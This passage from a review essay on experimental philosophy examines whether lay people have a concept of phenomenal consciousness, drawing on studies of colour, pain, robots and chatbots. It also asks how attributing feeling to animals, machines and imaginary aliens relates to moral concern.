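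The evidence on colour is more divided. Jonathan Cohen and Shaun Nichols asked participants about an alien who calls a ripe tomato green and a human who calls it red. Only 47% said that one of them was right, while the rest thought there was no fact of the matter. Pendaran Roberts and colleagues criticised the study's methods, and in their own study 72.3% of participants took colours to be in the objects. Researchers also disagree about pain. Some think that the ordinary concept of pain has both a bodily and a mental side, and that people use one or the other depending on the context.

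The naive account is also incomplete, because it does not explain why people accept that a metal box can be red but not that a metal arm can contain a pain. Presumably they think that only living bodies can contain pains, but then their answers depend largely on their beliefs about materials.

The soldier study may even support Sytsma's opponents. A person who says the soldier has a pain he does not feel must distinguish the pain from the feeling of it. That feeling is at least close to what philosophers call phenomenal.

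### Do these studies measure the right concept?

Wyrwa thinks the whole dispute rests on experiments that cannot answer the question. The philosophers' concept covers many kinds of state, including mental images and, for some philosophers, thoughts and the sense of self. To test whether lay people have that concept, researchers should therefore ask about all these kinds of state, and about non-phenomenal states for comparison. None of the 16 papers in Wyrwa's table did so, even when he combined each paper's experiments.

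A narrow selection of mental states also leaves other explanations open. For example, seeing red and feeling pain are both automatic, and both carry information that may matter for survival. If people had treated the two states alike, they might have been responding to one of these features rather than to phenomenal consciousness.

This criticism applies best to studies that claim to have found the concept. Sytsma's claim is negative, and one clear mistake can be enough to show that somebody lacks a concept. For example, anyone who sincerely says that an apple is a mammal does not know what a mammal is. Wyrwa replies that we can ask people directly about mammals but not about phenomenal consciousness. Researchers have to use phrases such as "seeing red" and assume that lay people connect them with phenomenal states, but whether they do is part of what the experiments were meant to find out.

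This answer seems right, but it depends more on the ambiguity objection than on the number of states. Adding emotions and mental images to the questionnaire would not help if people took every question to be about detection or behaviour. Wyrwa concludes that we still don't know whether lay people have the concept, and the evidence supports him.

### What surveys about chatbots add

An early study of chatbots, by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming in 2024, surveyed 300 people in the United States. The University of Waterloo reports that two-thirds thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. A newer Polish survey, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, asked 1,736 people to rate its capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to it. "At least minimal" is a low bar on such a scale, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters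 of Poles are convinced that ChatGPT has experiences.

These surveys show that many people do not rule out machine consciousness, but the surveys do not repeat the test with Jimmy. That test depends on comparing two states that philosophers put in the same category, and an overall rating of consciousness does not allow that comparison. Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, also argue that people ordinarily use "consciousness" for being awake, aware and in control, so someone who gives ChatGPT a high rating may mean that it keeps track of the conversation.

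Researchers can avoid this problem by defining experience for respondents, but then, as with Peressini's experiencers, they are instead testing whether people can apply a concept they have just been given.

Surveys that ask about many mental states are more useful here. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 people rate a language model's mental capacities and then make decisions with its advice. People who attributed more intelligence to the model took its advice more often, while those who attributed more experience to it did so less often. People evidently distinguish between a chatbot's intelligence and its experience. But "experience" in this study included emotions, so the result does not show whether people would put seeing red in the same category.

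### What the reviews left open

In the abstracts of his 2010 and 2014 reviews, Sytsma raises three questions about ordinary people: how they understand states such as pain, whether they sort mental states as philosophers do, and whether they have the concept of phenomenal consciousness.

Researchers studying how people understand particular states have since gone well beyond robots, as the work on pain and colour shows. Reuter adds that people distinguish being angry from feeling angry. He stresses that answers vary a lot, both between people and within the same person, and that nobody yet knows why. It is unclear, for example, whether patients with chronic pain have the same concept of pain as healthy people.

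The best evidence on how people sort mental states comes from studies that ask about many at once. In 2017, Kara Weisman and colleagues had each participant rate one entity, such as a beetle or a robot, on a wide range of capacities. The answers fell into three groups: bodily states such as hunger and pain, social emotions such as pride and embarrassment, and a third group that included seeing, remembering and choosing. Bertram Malle found much the same three groups in 2019. This supports Sytsma, because people again treated seeing and pain differently, this time without a story about coloured boxes.

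It is harder to say whether people have the concept, because of a finding about dreams. Reuter reports that in several studies, including Malle's and Sytsma and Snater's, people grouped dreaming and vivid imagining with feelings such as pain more closely than they had grouped seeing with those feelings. He suggests that people may recognise what these states have in common when they think about what goes on inside a mind, but miss it when they think about coloured objects. But people might also group dreams with pain because they think both require a living body.

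## Does seeing an animal or a machine as able to feel go with moral concern for it?

In the 2010 review, Sytsma asked only whether people's attributions of experience are "related" to their judgments about right and wrong, and left open which affects which. Believing that pigs suffer might lead someone to stop eating bacon, but wanting to eat bacon might also lead someone to believe that pigs feel very little.

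### The phenomenal stance

In 2006, Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack proposed that people have a special way of regarding things as subjects of experience, which they called the phenomenal stance. The name alludes to Dennett's three stances. We can treat a chess computer, for example, as an object that obeys the laws of physics, as a device designed for a purpose, or as an agent that wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance. Robbins and Jack thought his list was incomplete because none of the three involves treating something as able to feel.

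Gough (2024), in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, explains that Robbins and Jack's phenomenal stance requires both attributing a state such as pain to a creature and having "a felt appreciation" of what that state is like, which comes from instinctive empathy. People who take the stance usually enjoy seeing another creature's pleasure and find its distress upsetting. A vet who records a dog's pain on a chart but feels nothing has attributed pain to the dog without taking the phenomenal stance.

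Defining the stance to include distress at suffering makes part of its link with moral concern true by definition. Evidence could, however, refute the claim that the capacity to take this stance is separate, in the mind and the brain, from the capacity to attribute beliefs and intentions. Psychopaths are an obvious group to study. Phelan and Waytz (2012), in *The Moral Cognition/Consciousness Connection*, cite research by Blair and colleagues which found that psychopaths attribute guilt differently from other people. This finding fits the proposal but concerns only one emotion.

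Robbins and Jack also used their idea to explain why consciousness seems so puzzling. They suggested that the brain systems for thinking about physical things and for empathising compete, and that little information passes between them. This would make it hard to think of the same brain as both a lump of tissue and somebody who is suffering, whatever the truth about consciousness.

### Why would anyone ask whether fish feel?

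Knobe and Prinz looked for a link with morality in their 2008 article on companies. They asked participants why a person might want to know whether fish can remember things, or whether fish can feel. Participants asked about memory tended to mention predicting, explaining or controlling what fish do, while those asked about feeling tended to mention how we ought to treat fish.

The contrast suggests that people see questions about feeling as morally important. But the participants were explaining why someone else was curious. They did not say whether they thought fish could feel or whether it was wrong to hurt them, so the study cannot show that people who attribute feelings to fish treat them any better.

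The study also doesn't show which feelings people had in mind. If Knobe and Prinz had asked why someone would want to know whether fish see red, participants might well have mentioned an angler choosing a lure. That answer would suggest that people were concerned about suffering, not phenomenal consciousness in general.

### Frogs, robots and God

Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) measured both attributions of mental capacities and moral judgments. Its online surveys asked people to compare two characters at a time, for example by judging whether a frog or a fetus is more capable of feeling hunger. The characters included a baby, an adult, a dead person, several animals, a robot and God. Reuter reports that over 1,200 people took part.

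The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together. They found two dimensions. Experience included the capacities for hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, while Agency included self-control, memory, planning and thought. (This Agency is unrelated to the agency model.) People can attribute one without the other. As Knobe explains in Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, they were willing to say that God could think, remember and plan, but not that God could feel pleasure, pain or fear. The same researchers later found exactly the same pattern in the mental states people attributed to Google.

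People tended to be most reluctant to harm characters that scored high on Experience, and to think that characters that scored high on Agency deserved punishment for doing wrong. Philosophers call the first group moral patients, meaning beings that others can wrong, and the second moral agents, meaning beings that can do wrong. A baby, for example, is a moral patient but hardly a moral agent.

This is better evidence for a link than the fish study, but it comes from comparing characters. People generally think that a dog feels more than a robot does, and they would rather not hurt the dog. This does not show that the people who attribute the most feeling to dogs are the kindest to them. Reuter reports that the two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variance in the data, but the figure is that high partly because the analysis used average scores for a small set of characters, and averages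 hide disagreements between people.

Experience in this study also differs from phenomenal consciousness. It covers states such as hunger, fear, pain and rage, which matter to the creature that has them, but the survey did not ask about seeing colours. If it had, sight might have fallen under Agency, since Weisman and colleagues later found that people group it with remembering and choosing. The study's results therefore bear on the moral question but do little to answer the classification question.

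### Is it consciousness or emotion that matters?

One of Wyrwa's (2025) main objections to Robbins and Jack, in *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance*, is that defenders of the phenomenal stance often treat phenomenal and emotional states as the same thing. Yet some conscious states, such as seeing a grey wall, involve no emotion, and some emotions may not be conscious.

He also objects that the phenomenal stance requires lay people to recognise the phenomenal character of experience, whereas experiments suggest that they have no concept of it. This objection seems less damaging, because a child can wince at a friend's grazed knee without having a concept that covers both pain and the sight of red. Robbins and Jack's account requires people to appreciate what particular states are like, and perhaps people could do that one state at a time.

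Wyrwa found that attributing some conscious states to a subject made people see it as less of a moral patient. This result is harder to answer, because if we care more about others the more phenomenal states we attribute to them, no such attribution should reduce our concern. If we say that a man enjoys frightening children, we attribute an experience to him, but that would hardly make anyone more anxious about his welfare. Wyrwa also found that attributing conscious states affects how people see both moral agents and moral patients, so the division between the two is less sharp than the phenomenal stance implies.

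He proposes an "affective stance" instead, in which moral concern depends on attributing emotions, moods and similar states. This is close to the valence account, which does not easily explain why people say that the robot Jimmy sees red but feels no pain. Whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant may matter more when people decide how to treat a creature than when they decide what it can do.

### Clever monkeys and imaginary aliens

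The ability to feel may not be the only reason for moral concern about a creature, and philosophers disagree about this. Peter Singer held that the capacity for suffering and enjoyment is "a prerequisite for having interests at all", while Kant tied morality to being a rational agent.

Two years after his first review, Sytsma returned to the moral question in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing* (Sytsma and Machery, 2012). Sytsma and Machery suggested that both philosophical traditions reflect how ordinary people think. They proposed that people use two independent cues to judge whether a being has moral standing, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. Like Gray and colleagues, they called these cues Experience and Agency, but they defined Experience more narrowly, as the capacity to feel pain and pleasure. They defined Agency as the complexity of a creature's thinking and way of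 life.

They tested the proposal in experiments about monkeys and imagined aliens, and concluded that intelligence and a complex way of life increase people's moral concern for a creature, as does its capacity to feel. Aliens are useful because intelligence and feeling are hard to separate in familiar animals. Most people probably think a chimpanzee surpasses a frog in both, but a researcher can invent a species that is highly intelligent and feels nothing.

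If Sytsma and Machery are right, seeing an animal or a machine as able to feel does go with moral concern for it, but it is only part of what guides that concern. Someone might object to destroying an intelligent machine while being certain that it cannot suffer. Their further suggestion that ordinary moral thinking helped produce the two philosophical traditions is more speculative, because surveys of people living today cannot rule out the opposite, that centuries of philosophy and religion have shaped what ordinary people think.

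Moral concern for an animal may also depend on more than its intelligence and its capacity for pleasure and pain. *Cruel nature* reports four studies on non-human animals which suggest that harmfulness, meaning a harmful rather than benevolent disposition, matters at least as much as either. People might therefore protect a dolphin before a shark even if they thought both felt pain equally.

### Which aliens would people save?

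Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, used imaginary aliens to find out which signs of consciousness affect moral concern. In three experiments, a total of 652 English-speaking adults read about pairs of alien species that differed in one respect. They then imagined that a fire had trapped a group of each species, chose which group to save, and rated how conscious each species was. The researchers deliberately did not define "conscious".

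The experiments measured concern by the number of aliens in each group. One group always contained ten aliens with the feature being tested, such as the ability to recognise themselves in a mirror. The other group, without the feature, also started at ten. It grew by one for the next participant whenever someone saved the aliens with the feature, and shrank by one whenever someone saved the aliens without it. After many participants, its size settled around the point at which people valued the two groups equally. The table gives the averages from the second experiment, which had 212 participants.

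| Feature | Aliens without it that people valued as much as ten with it |
|---|---|
| Can tell very similar things apart, such as shades of red | 16.2 |
| Can link a light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Recognises itself in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Has DNA made of the same bases as human DNA | 12.2 |
| Has eyes side by side | 11.1 |
| Has red blood | 10.9 |
| Has two limbs and not five | 10.1 |
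| Hides when caught stealing | 9.7 |

The third experiment, with 390 participants, confirmed that every feature except the number of limbs and hiding raised an alien's moral value.

The result for shades of red is hard to explain with Wyrwa's affective stance, because telling two reds apart is not an emotion. Participants may have assumed that an alien with finer senses also has a richer emotional life, or they may have admired its abilities, as the two-cue proposal predicts. When the first experiment varied the aliens' emotional lives, both species had good and bad moods and differed only in how complex their feelings were, so the figures do not show that sight matters more than suffering.

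Features that made aliens seem more conscious generally also made people more willing to save them, but self-awareness was an exception. Being able to recognise oneself in a mirror raised ratings of consciousness more than any other feature in the second and third experiments, yet it added less moral value than being able to tell shades apart. The consciousness ratings may not have measured phenomenal consciousness, since people ordinarily use "conscious" to mean awake and aware.

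### Does moral concern come first?

Even where attributions and concern go together, the alien experiment does not show which affects which. Participants who saved the aliens with human-like DNA also rated them as more conscious, while those who saved the other group saw no difference. Participants may have saved the aliens they thought were conscious. But they chose before giving the ratings, and someone who has just left ten aliens to burn has a motive for deciding that those aliens were no more conscious than the ones they saved. Mazor and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment and found no evidence that beliefs about consciousness explain why people favour aliens with human-like biology. They nevertheless state in their abstract that such beliefs partly explain it, which is more than this result supports.

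Other research suggests that moral attitudes can influence which mental states people attribute to others. Phelan and Waytz cite studies from the 1970s on dehumanisation, in which people treat others as lacking basic conscious states. Dehumanisation makes cruelty easier, but people also use it afterwards to justify what they have done. Reuter describes experiments in which people's judgments of how happy somebody was depended strongly on whether that person led a morally good life. Jack and Robbins themselves argued in 2012 that the influence runs in both directions.

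Gough goes further and argues that moral status partly determines whether a creature actually is phenomenally conscious. Most philosophers who link the two think instead that a creature matters morally because it is conscious. On Gough's view, everything that is conscious has moral status, but some things have moral status without being conscious, such as people in comas. He grants that the phenomenal stance gives his view only weak support, since how people attribute a state may reveal little about what the state is.

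His main argument comes from the scientific dispute about pain in fish. By his account, both sides agree that fish have a state that helps them avoid damage, responds to painkillers and changes their later behaviour. They disagree about how closely this state must resemble human pain. Fish resemble humans in some ways and differ in others, so scientists need a reason to treat certain similarities as the important ones.

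Some of the scientists say they choose criteria that reflect pain's function of avoiding damage. Gough replies that they also test whether a fish will accept a disadvantage to get a painkiller, even though the painkiller does not protect it from damage. He thinks this test makes sense because it shows that the fish's state is bad for it, which is what matters morally.

A simpler explanation is that a reflex cannot easily explain why a fish would give something up to get a painkiller, so the test would be useful even to a scientist with no interest in ethics. And if moral concern does guide the choice of tests, that may only explain why scientists want to know whether fish feel pain, which does not itself depend on that concern.

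According to the ambiguity objection, people think of experience when asked about the robot Jimmy's pain but not when asked about his sight. Gough also suggests that, if so, this may be because pain matters more morally and engages our empathy, an explanation that does not depend on his theory of consciousness. But people in the alien experiments gave moral weight to telling shades of red apart, so they do not always treat sight as morally neutral.
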